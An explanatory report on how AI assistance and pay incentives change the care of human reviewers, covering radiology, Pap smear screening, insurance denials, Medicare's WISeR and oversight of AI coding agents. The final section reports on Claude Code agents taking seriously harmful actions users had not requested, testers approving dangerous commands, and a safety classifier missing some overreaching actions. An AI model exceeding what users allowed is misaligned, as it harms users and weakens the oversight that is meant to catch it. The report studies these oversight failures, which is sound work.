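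In a 2020 study of when a firm should let a person or an AI decide, Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans suggested that good AI may replace human effort instead of adding to it. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), such work implies that a firm may do better by revealing only part of the AI's information, so that people keep gathering evidence themselves. Lu and Tomlin (2025), cited in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, also show that a prediction program can lead managers to put less effort into their own sales forecasts.

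### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known experiment on this question is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters and randomly assigned each either no AI or an AI of one of three quality levels. Each recruiter decided from 44 job applications which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters were paid their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it before the 32 applications that counted.

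| AI's accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs spent about 11 seconds less on each application than recruiters with the worse one, a clear difference, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. Dell'Acqua concluded that the recruiters with the better AI had "fallen asleep at the wheel". But the worse AI seems to have made people look more closely than usual, and there is little sign that the better one made them look less closely.

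The evidence on accuracy is weak. The one-point difference between the two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell’Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that took the recruiters' confidence into account, and the group with the worse AI did better on that scale, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06). The 53% figure is also puzzling, because recruiters who departed from the AI on 47 of every 100 applications and still got 75 right would have had to catch nearly all of its 25 mistakes.

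Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the good AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, while recruiters using it were right only about 74% of the time. For every 100 applications, they must have overruled about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones, so by that measure they interfered too much. Collins also notes that Dell'Acqua described the two AIs with different words as well as different numbers, such as performing "very well" or only "well", so the wording may have caused some of the difference. Collins expects the results on time to hold up better than those on accuracy.

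Dell'Acqua's theory also fits mammography poorly in one respect. He assumes that anyone who makes the effort gets the right answer. Under that assumption, a mediocre AI can do harm because people rely on it instead of making the effort, while a useless one does no harm because people ignore it. Radiologists miss some cancers however hard they look, so relying on a good AI harms patients less than his model implies.

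### Radiologists and fact-checkers

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested professional radiologists with and without AI predictions, and with and without background information that the AI lacked. The background information improved their performance, but the AI predictions made no difference on average. The AI alone did better than about three-quarters of the radiologists, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*.

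The radiologists changed their assessments in response to the AI, but they gave it too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both were often based on the same features of the image. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 10% chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. A shadow on the image multiplies the odds by four, giving 4 to 9, or 31%. The AI then raises an alarm. If the alarm were independent evidence, it would also multiply the odds by four, giving 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the AI is reacting to the same shadow, the chance of disease is still about 31%.

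Paying more for careful reading would not necessarily correct this mistake, because the radiologist may be trying hard but reasoning badly. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to combine the two sources properly, a hospital should usually give each case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested that idea in an online fact-checking experiment that gave participants a financial incentive to be accurate. People judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes after seeing the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned to each one. The researchers measured how often people were right at each level of AI confidence, used those measurements to predict how well five ways of dividing the work would perform, and then tested all five on people. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage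 points of the result.

The fact-checkers made less effort when the AI was confident, as the theory predicts, but this only slightly affected the quality of their own judgement. Like the radiologists, they gave the AI too little weight, though mainly because they overrated their own judgement, whereas the radiologists had underrated the AI. On statements where the AI was confident, the fact-checkers would have been right more often if they had followed it. It was best to show them all the AI's information, because the benefit of the information outweighed the lost effort.

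The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people. Showing those people the AI's estimate made little difference. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. With that model, the best arrangement still sent some statements to people, but far fewer, and it was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

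These results may not carry over to screening, because the fact-checking experiment counted both kinds of mistake equally. If five in 1,000 women had cancer, a program that cleared every woman would be right 99.5% of the time but miss every cancer.

Neither experiment varied how much people earned for being careful. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes research that did change the incentives, and traces over-reliance on AI partly to rewards that gave people too little reason to check it. Adjusting the rewards improved the combined performance of people and AI, but people found the work more mentally demanding and completed fewer tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would lead us to expect this trade-off, and an employer who wants careful review has to accept the lower output.

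### Conscience, lawsuits and reputation

Radiologists have reasons other than pay to be careful. For example, the weekend readers in Schwartz and colleagues' study spent longer on mammograms with more marks, for no extra pay.

To add conscience to the formula, suppose a radiologist minds missing a cancer as much as losing $20,000, whether or not anyone traces the miss. Adding the expected penalty of $6,000 (2% of $300,000) brings the total cost of a missed cancer to $26,000, so a careful look is worth $13.00 without a machine and $1.95 with one that misses 15% of cancers. Conscience makes the radiologist more careful in both cases, but the machine still reduces the motive by 85%, because it makes a careful look less likely to save anyone. A habit of examining every image completely, whatever the odds, would not weaken like this. Professional training can teach such habits, although Knowledge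 at Wharton warns that norms alone will not keep people attentive when the AI rarely fails.

The threat of a lawsuit or a damaged reputation encourages careful reading only to the extent that a missed cancer is likely to be traced to the radiologist. That is unlikely when the cancer is found years later or nobody compares it with the earlier mammogram. Software could make tracing more likely for some cancers, because a stored mark that the radiologist dismissed is easy evidence against them. But this gives radiologists a reason to recall women whose mammograms have marks, not to search the unmarked parts of the image.

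*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) examines whether the law should hold developers or users liable for harm caused by an AI's errors. In its model, making users liable can be worthwhile only if it leads them to monitor the AI. If a hospital's insurer pays the claims and its radiologists never hear about them, making the hospital liable would not lead the radiologists to check more carefully.

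### When less checking is the right choice

The theory predicts the largest drop in scrutiny when errors are rare, reviewers cannot tell where the machine is likely to fail, misses are seldom traced back to the reviewer, and each extra second of review costs the reviewer money. American screening with accurate software would meet all four conditions, but early CAD did not because it produced many false marks.

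But less scrutiny is not always a loss. Suppose that missing a cancer does $300,000 worth of harm to the patient, and that looking harder takes 30 seconds of a radiologist's time at $250 an hour, or $2.08. The value to the reviewer is still 2% of the value to patients:

| Share of cancers the machine misses | Value of a careful look to patients | Value to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | $150.00 | $3.00 |
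| 15% | $22.50 | $0.45 |
| 1% | $1.50 | $0.03 |

With no machine, a careful look is worth its cost to both patients and the reviewer. At 15%, patients still benefit by far more than $2.08, but the reviewer has no financial reason to look carefully, so payment can do real damage here. At 1%, a careful look costs more than it is worth even to patients, and a clinic would do better to use the radiologist's time elsewhere. The calculation ignores needless recalls, which would make a careful look less worthwhile in every row.

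Whether faster reading is better for patients also depends on whether there is a shortage of radiologists. With the machine that misses 15%, radiologists would have to look more closely at about 13,300 mammograms to find one more cancer, which would take an extra 111 hours. In that time they could read nearly 2,700 mammograms from a waiting list, about 13 of them from women with cancer. Faster reading is probably better for patients if those women would otherwise wait months for a result, but the saved time benefits only the clinic if nobody is waiting.

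## Speed and pay in Pap smear reading and insurance claims

Laboratories that read Pap smears and companies that review insurance claims both use software to do part of an expert's work, and both have been accused of rushing. The laboratories were rushing before they had the software, and American regulators responded by limiting how many slides a person may read in a day. At the insurer Cigna, doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds signing off each denial chosen by software, which is probably the clearest documented case of human review as a formality. Medicare's WISeR program, which began in 2026, pays technology companies a share of the spending they prevent. Use of the targeted procedures has fallen, but nobody yet knows how much of the care patients went without was unnecessary.

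### Payment per slide and the 1988 law

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix on a glass slide. A screener, usually a laboratory specialist called a cytotechnologist, searches it under a microscope for abnormal cells. Pathologists examine the slides the screener finds suspicious, but most slides the screener calls negative are not checked again. If a hurried screener misses abnormal cells, the patient therefore usually receives a normal result, much as when a single radiologist misses a cancer on a mammogram.

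In the 1980s some American laboratories paid screeners by the slide. In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal published Walt Bogdanich's investigation "The Pap Test Misses Much Cervical Cancer through Labs' Errors", which described cut-rate laboratories whose screeners had a financial reason to rush. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that screeners paid this way will put speed ahead of accuracy, and no software was involved. But cut-rate laboratories may also have been careless in other ways, so the investigation cannot show how many cancers were missed because of payment per slide. Birdsong (2012) cited the investigation nearly 25 years later when presenting professional societies' views on workload limits.

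Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, known as CLIA. The law told the federal health department to set a daily maximum and to require rechecks. The regulations that followed contain these rules:

- A screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every laboratory where they work, and must spend at least eight hours on that many.
- A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based on the screener's accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months.
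- The laboratory must recheck at least 10% of the Pap smears that screeners call negative, before it reports those results.
- When a patient turns out to have cancer or a high-grade abnormality, the laboratory must re-examine any negative slides it still has from her previous five years.

Reading 100 slides in eight hours leaves an average of 4.8 minutes per slide, including breaks. The 100-slide figure came from expert consensus, according to *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation by an FDA official (Gutierrez, 2016).

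The federal limit restricts pace but not how screeners are paid. A screener who is paid per slide and already examines 100 a day can't earn more by going faster, but one who examines 60 can. The personal limits are meant to address this incentive, since a supervisor can hold a less accurate screener to 60.

Supervisors can base those limits on the results of the rechecks. Suppose a screener clears 15,000 slides a year and one in 200 of them is abnormal. That makes 75 mistakes, and a 10% recheck would include seven or eight of them. This is enough to expose a careless screener within a year, although the other 67 or so patients would still receive a false all-clear. The five-year review later catches some of those mistakes and traces each one to the screener who made it, which gives screeners a stronger reason to look carefully.

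### Machines that choose what the screener sees

The FDA approved Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System in 2003 and Becton Dickinson's competing system, FocalPoint, in 2008. Each scans a slide and picks out the areas, called fields of view, that are most likely to contain abnormal cells. The ThinPrep system shows the screener 22 of them, according to Faison (2012). If all 22 look normal and the sample is adequate, the slide counts as negative, and no human looks at the rest of it. The screener examines the whole slide by hand if anything looks abnormal or if the machine fails to find any fields.

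This is a planned reduction in human reading, like the one in the MASAI trial. A screener who looks carefully at all 22 fields will still miss abnormal cells elsewhere on the slide.

Screeners were allowed to read more slides a day with the machines. *Automated Cytology Workload* (Gill, 2012) gives the limits as 200 slides a day for one system and 170 for the other, compared with 100 by hand. At 200 slides, a screener has an average of 2.4 minutes per slide. The limits came from the manufacturers' own workload studies. Gutierrez notes that researchers in those studies recorded hours worked and slides finished, but not the time spent on each slide. The studies therefore could not show how long a difficult slide took.

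Laboratories could use the machines to find more abnormalities at the old pace or to read more slides. According to an article in CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, faster screening cancels out the sensitivity gained from imaging, because accuracy depends on the time spent looking. The article draws on Renshaw and Elsheikh's review of the research. In 2010, Elsheikh and colleagues reported that accuracy fell significantly when screeners using the ThinPrep system read more than 100 slides a day.

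These findings support the prediction that people become less accurate when they review more cases in the same time, even with a machine's help. They do not isolate the effect of payment, because a salaried screener with a high quota faces the same pressure. CAP Today described even 100 slides a day as too many for most screeners. Gill, an independent consultant, thought that almost any lower limit would help but would not be enough on its own.

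### Counting half-slides

By 2010 laboratories were interpreting the machines' labels in different ways, and some supervisors were not setting the personal limits that the regulations required. The FDA responded with a single method of counting:

- A slide on which the screener looks only at the machine's fields counts as half a slide.
- A slide that the screener reads entirely by hand counts as one.
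- A slide that needs both counts as one and a half.

The total may not exceed 100 in a day of at least eight hours. If a share *a* of the machine-scanned slides needs a full review after the fields, each slide counts on average as 0.5 × (1 − *a*) + 1.5 × *a*, which equals 0.5 + *a*. The most slides a screener can examine is therefore 100 / (0.5 + *a*):

| Share needing full review | Most slides a day | What 200 slides would count as |
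|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 100 |
| 10% | About 167 | 120 |
| 20% | About 143 | 140 |
| 30% | 125 | 160 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 |

The old figure of 200 slides remained legal only for a screener who never needed to review a whole slide. If 20% of slides needed full review, reading 200 at the pace the FDA assumed would take more than 11 hours.

A screener's slide count includes work for every employer. In one of the FDA's examples, a screener works four hours at one laboratory, where the slides count as 40, and four at another, where they count as 47.5, for a total of 87.5. The agency warned laboratories never to treat the maximum as a productivity target.

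This way of counting allows more time for difficult slides, but a screener under pressure still has a reason to avoid reviewing them in full. A full review uses as much of the screener's allowance as clearing two other slides from their fields alone. If a laboratory pays or judges screeners by the number of slides they finish, calling a doubtful cell normal lets them finish more.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later timed 102 screeners. Gutierrez reported that the median time for a full manual review was close to the 4.8 minutes implied by the limit of 100 slides, and that using the slower times in the data could mean lowering the limit. Gutierrez proposed a pilot scheme in which the machine would weight its slide count by each screener's recent speed, within a set range. This would suit people who work at different paces, but it would also give a higher limit to someone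 who had recently been rushing. A screener's speed is a poor guide to how much time they need unless someone also checks their accuracy. Birdsong, on behalf of the professional societies, said they wanted regulators to reassess the limits by looking at how workload affects sensitivity.

States can set stricter limits. In August, New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed standards that would limit a screener to 80 gynecologic slides in a workday of at least eight hours, or six minutes each. The limit would be 100 when the total includes other kinds of slides.

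### Cigna's batches of denials

American insurers may refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. Many states require one of the insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna had built a system to complete these reviews almost instantly.

The system, called PXDX (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), checked claims against a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. It did not use machine learning. When a claim did not match the list, the software marked it for denial, and a company doctor signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending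 an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that pace, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. One doctor alone denied 121,000 claims in that period.

The savings depended on this speed. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse and then a doctor examine, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had been paying many small claims without question. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list, and it went on to do so. It expected to deny 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Even at $200 each, ordinary reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the expected savings.

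These doctors had neither the time nor the records to disagree with the software, so their attention hardly mattered, and automation bias does not explain what they did. They were Cigna employees who received a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had handled, and ProPublica did not report that they were paid per claim. An employer can evidently encourage speed by measuring it, without paying for each case.

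Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that because the reviews took place after treatment, patients were not denied care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team designed the system, said it stopped payment for unnecessary or even harmful care, and that requiring doctors to review each rejection by hand would add administrative cost.

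That defence is reasonable if the list is right. A doctor who spends five minutes confirming that a plan does not cover a test for a particular illness may add nothing. But Cigna had little way of learning when the list was wrong, because it expected only 5% of patients to appeal, which would leave 285,000 of 300,000 denials without further review.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that showed a vitamin D deficiency. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previous record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Few patients have the knowledge or patience to pursue a $350 claim that far.

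Cigna members sued the company in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they claimed that Cigna broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue, without deciding whether Cigna's reviews were lawful.

### Predictions of how long patients need care

Other disputes concern software that estimates how long an older patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) reports that AI-assisted blanket denials have led to class actions and congressional investigations. Many of these concern Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover Medicare patients for a fixed payment and keep much of what they do not spend.

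In the best-known case, families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023 over a program called nH Predict. They allege that the company used its predictions to stop paying for care that patients' doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth replied that the program only helps staff and families plan care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let the contract claims go ahead and dismissed most of the others, but did not decide whether the families' allegations were true. Humana faces a similar suit over the same program.

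The families say that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to about two appeals and two reversals. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the reversal rate is almost no help in judging whether the other 998 denials were wrong.

In November 2023, the news site STAT reported that managers at the UnitedHealth subsidiary that ran the program told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the software predicted. For a 20-day stay, that is less than five hours. A target averaged over many patients would leave more room, but staff would still be judged on how closely they agreed with the software they were supposed to check.

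### How Medicare pays for denials in WISeR

Traditional fee-for-service Medicare has seldom required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, changed that on 1 January 2026 for some procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. These include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and some skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can request approval in advance or have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays. In each state, one technology company handles the reviews with the help of AI.

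The payment design is in CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). For each denied request that does not later result in a paid claim, the company receives roughly

average Medicare payment for the procedure × (1 − usual denial rate) × company's share × quality adjustment

The usual denial rate is the percentage of such claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors were already rejecting as medically unnecessary. CMS subtracts this rate to avoid paying for savings it would have had anyway. The American Hospital Association said CMS had indicated that a company's share would be 10% to 20%, according to HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers.

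Suppose a procedure costs $5,000, the usual denial rate is 3% and the company's share is 15%. With no reduction for quality, the company earns $5,000 × 0.97 × 0.15 = $727.50 from a denial that stands and nothing from an approval.

CMS defends this by arguing that doctors in traditional Medicare earn more by performing more procedures, including unnecessary ones, and that a reviewer who gains from refusing some of them has the opposite incentive. The agency cites estimates that a quarter of American health spending is wasteful. It also tried to choose procedures that could safely be delayed. But opposing incentives don't necessarily produce the right decision for a particular patient.

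CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several safeguards against wrongful denials:

- A licensed clinician must review every denial of a request.
- Doctors may resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss each resubmission with another clinician, and the company bears the cost of reviewing it again.
- The company receives only one payment however many times it denies the same request, and none if an appeal succeeds.
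- CMS audits decisions, reduces payment for inaccurate or late ones, and can withhold payment or end a company's contract.

The rules on resubmissions and appeals make it costly for the company to deny a request wrongly if the doctor contests the denial. They discourage wrong denials much less if the doctor or patient gives up, because the company then keeps the fee. The clinician requirement resembles the state laws that applied to Cigna. It specifies who must review a denial but sets no minimum time, so it would not by itself prevent a clinician from approving denials in batches.

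The quality adjustment is also small. Low scores reduce payment by only 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which cites CMS records released to it. In the example, a company with 1,000 lasting denials and a perfect score earns $727,500. If it added 200 wrongful denials that nobody overturned and lost 10% of its pay for poor quality, it would earn $785,700, or $58,200 more. With a 10% reduction, a company still earns more overall if its lasting denials rise by more than about 11%. The threat of losing the contract is probably a much stronger deterrent, if CMS is willing to use it.

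Friese of Humata Health, one of the six companies, told HFMA that the companies had no say in the payment model and that commercial insurers pay Humata differently.

### WISeR's first year

The program began badly. CMS expected decisions within three days, but the EFF found one request that went unanswered for 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS sent warnings or demands for information to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. CMS questioned "denial patterns" at Virtix Health, which the EFF says denied more requests than it approved in the first three months.

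Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, which had sent no decision letters, blamed a compressed schedule and said its technical problems had not affected clinical review. The letters don't show that patients lost care they needed. But doctors told CMS that patients were in severe pain while they waited, and hospitals in Washington said approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

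At least one failure favoured approval. Before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio company, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until it was. A company paid only for denials earns nothing by approving every request, so the decision reflected the rushed schedule more than the payment formula.

The best evidence on the program's effect comes from a study by Neprash and Barnett, published in JAMA in October 2026, which compared the six states with others over the first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives these changes in use:

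| | WISeR states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other WISeR procedures | −22% | −4% |
| Procedures planned for WISeR but never included | −2% | +5% |

Use of the targeted procedures clearly fell compared with other states. As a check, use of the procedures that CMS dropped from the plan showed only a small difference, which was not statistically significant. The data include patients outside Medicare, whom WISeR doesn't affect, so use probably fell further among Medicare patients.

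The effect weakened between the first and second quarters. Some of the early fall may have come from procedures that were only delayed until the backlog cleared, or doctors may have learned what documents the companies wanted. Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the procedures that did not take place would have been wasteful, so lower use is consistent with both a program that works as intended and one that wears doctors down.

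WISeR may not last long enough for anyone to find out. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a proposal to repeal it, but a House committee had already approved a spending bill that would cut off its funding. That bill stalled, and the temporary law funding the government expires on 11 December 2026.

### Who pays for a mistake

The four kinds of review differ in who gains from speed or denial and in what happens after an error:

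| | Mammography in the US | Pap smears | Cigna's PXDX | WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is paid | Clinic and radiologist | Laboratory, and in some cases the screener | Insurer, which employs the doctors | Technology company |
| For what | Each examination, and until 2017 each use of the software | Each test or slide | Keeps money it does not pay out | Each denial that lasts |
| Who sees errors | Usually nobody until a cancer appears | Rechecker, for some slides | Patient who receives the bill | Patient and doctor, and CMS in audits |
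| How soon | Months or years | Before the result goes out if rechecked, otherwise years | Usually weeks | Days or weeks |
| Who bears them | The woman | The woman | The patient, financially | The patient, through delay or lost care |

Fast feedback seems to matter less than one might expect. A woman with a missed cancer may not know for years, while Cigna's patients learned of a denial by letter. Yet Cigna's reviews were far more superficial than any measured in mammography. The patients who saw the errors had little power to correct them, and the company saved money whenever they gave up. In Pap smear laboratories, the recheck shows some errors to a supervisor who can reduce the screener's workload.

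Reviewing claims also differs from reading images because Cigna and the WISeR companies gain from denials. A radiologist or screener who rushes saves time whatever the decision, and has no financial reason to prefer a missed cancer. Paying claim reviewers by the hour would remove their reason to hurry, but their employers would still have a reason to want denials.

Neither field has a clear case in which review stayed as careful as before under payment for volume. Nobody seems to have compared salaried Pap smear screeners with those paid per slide under the same daily limit. The closest case in mammography is the weekend readings that Schwartz and colleagues timed, but they did not measure whether the unpaid extra time helped radiologists find more cancers.

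WISeR is a partial counterexample, although its companies are paid for denials, not volume. In Texas, the first decision approved only 62% of requests, but approvals reached 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by the EFF and reported by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. The companies later approved 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first, even though each reversal could cost them a fee. Some doctors may have sent better documents in the meantime. The final rate was still below the 92% in Medicare Advantage, but the comparison is rough because CMS chose WISeR's procedures for being prone to waste. Human review in Texas changed many decisions, which Cigna's doctors could not have done without opening the files.

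## Human review of AI-written code and AI agents' actions

People who supervise AI coding tools check less as they gain experience. In a large test, when one such tool asked permission to run a clearly dangerous command, people refused only 14% of the time. But code reviews took longer at companies that adopted the tools, and by early 2026 open-source projects were reviewing most of the AI-written code they accepted. None of the studies measured whether pay or output targets affect how carefully people check.

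### The two jobs

A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits the change, usually as a "pull request". A colleague reads it, comments, and approves it or asks for revisions before the team merges it into the program. Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that this used to work because senior engineers could read code faster than junior ones could write it. Coding agents, AI programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves, now write code much faster than anyone can read it.

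The other job happens while the agent is working. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command or editing a file. The user could approve the action once, tell the agent not to ask again about similar commands, or turn the prompts off. A team can test finished code before using it, but an approved command takes effect immediately and may delete something important.

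### Approving an agent's steps

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people who began using Claude Code after 19 September 2025 let it run without any manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 or more did so in over 40%. Growing trust is one explanation, but the default setting required approval for every action, so some users may just have taken a while to change it. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users, and may have wanted fewer interruptions from the start.

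Users who keep the permission prompts approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful reviewers could have a rate this high, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The important measure is the share of dangerous commands that people stop.

Anthropic commissioned a test of this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and let through six that testers had refused.

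Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop suggests their attention faded, although those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click. Fading attention cannot explain most of the failures, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Testers may be more careful with their own projects, where they have something to lose. Anthropic also used the results to promote its automated check.

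Some users may not recognise a dangerous command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. More time or better pay would not help a user who sees only the script's name.

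### Replacing the prompts

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, decides which ones may run. The change deliberately reduces human checking, as the MASAI mammography trial did, but the evidence on outcomes is weaker because Anthropic did not randomly assign real users to work with or without auto mode.

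Instead it compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Which mode has more serious harm overall also depends on how often the systems flag each kind of session. If they flagged 1% of manually approved sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 7.2 per 10,000 sessions compared with 6.3 under manual approval.

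Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The company says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes.

### Watching and interrupting

Users who stop approving each step may still be supervising the agent. Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between two user messages, and the median turn lasts 45 seconds.

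The argument for watching an agent is that users have limited attention, and prompts about routine commands use it up. The users who rejected only 3% of permission prompts rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. A plan describes the whole task in terms a person can judge, whereas a single command may look harmless even when the agent has misunderstood what the user wants. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, most of the actions Anthropic observed were low-risk and reversible, so a user who notices a mistake late can often undo it.

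More interruptions do not necessarily mean better supervision. A user who approves each step has less need to interrupt, because refusing a prompt also stops the agent. Experienced users let about 91% of turns finish without interrupting, but the data do not show how many of those they watched. By January 2026 the longest turns had passed 45 minutes, long enough for most people to start doing something else. Watching is probably better than approving every step if the user actually watches and can undo the agent's actions, but irreversible actions still need a check before they happen.

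### Longer reviews

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the best evidence on companies. It uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. A later version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

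These reviewers were evidently still raising objections. But some firms may have tightened their approval rules after outages, according to an AI-written summary, Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code.

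A review can also take longer because the change is waiting in a queue. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change at Meta had 106% more lines than a year earlier and that each developer submitted 51% more changes, which together mean roughly three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

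Meta responded by letting software approve low-risk code changes without human review. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Developers later reversed the merged changes a third as often as other changes, and the merged changes caused failures in live services at one-fiftieth of the usual rate.

Those figures mainly show that the system selects safe changes. Meta's risk score can catch 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging the riskiest 10% of all changes. If ten out of 10,000 changes would cause incidents, the 1,000 flagged changes would contain six of them, or one in 167, and the other 9,000 would contain four, or one in 2,250. The unflagged changes would therefore look more than 13 times safer whoever reviewed them. To find out whether human review still adds anything, Meta would have to randomly assign similar low-risk changes to people or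 to the software.

### Changes merged unread

Two studies of GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, measured how often people review agents' work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 projects until February 2026. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 changes by agents with 5,574 by people in the same projects.

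| Measure | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Merged with no recorded human review, February 2026 (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues) | About 12% | About 14% |
| Reviewed only by the person who submitted the change or ran the agent, average project (same study) | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| Reviewed by anyone else, average project (same study) | 25.4% | 48.0% |
| Any visible human participation (Duma and colleagues) | 30.1% | 30.8% |

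The share of agents' changes that projects merged with no recorded human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to 12%. This contradicts the idea that people inevitably check less as they get used to AI. Projects also seemed to choose which changes to review. Those that merged some changes unreviewed skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, but for only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

But a second person is much less likely to look at an agent's change. Whether that is a loss depends on whether we count the agent as the author, which makes the developer who ran it an independent reviewer, or as just a tool, which means the developer is checking their own work.

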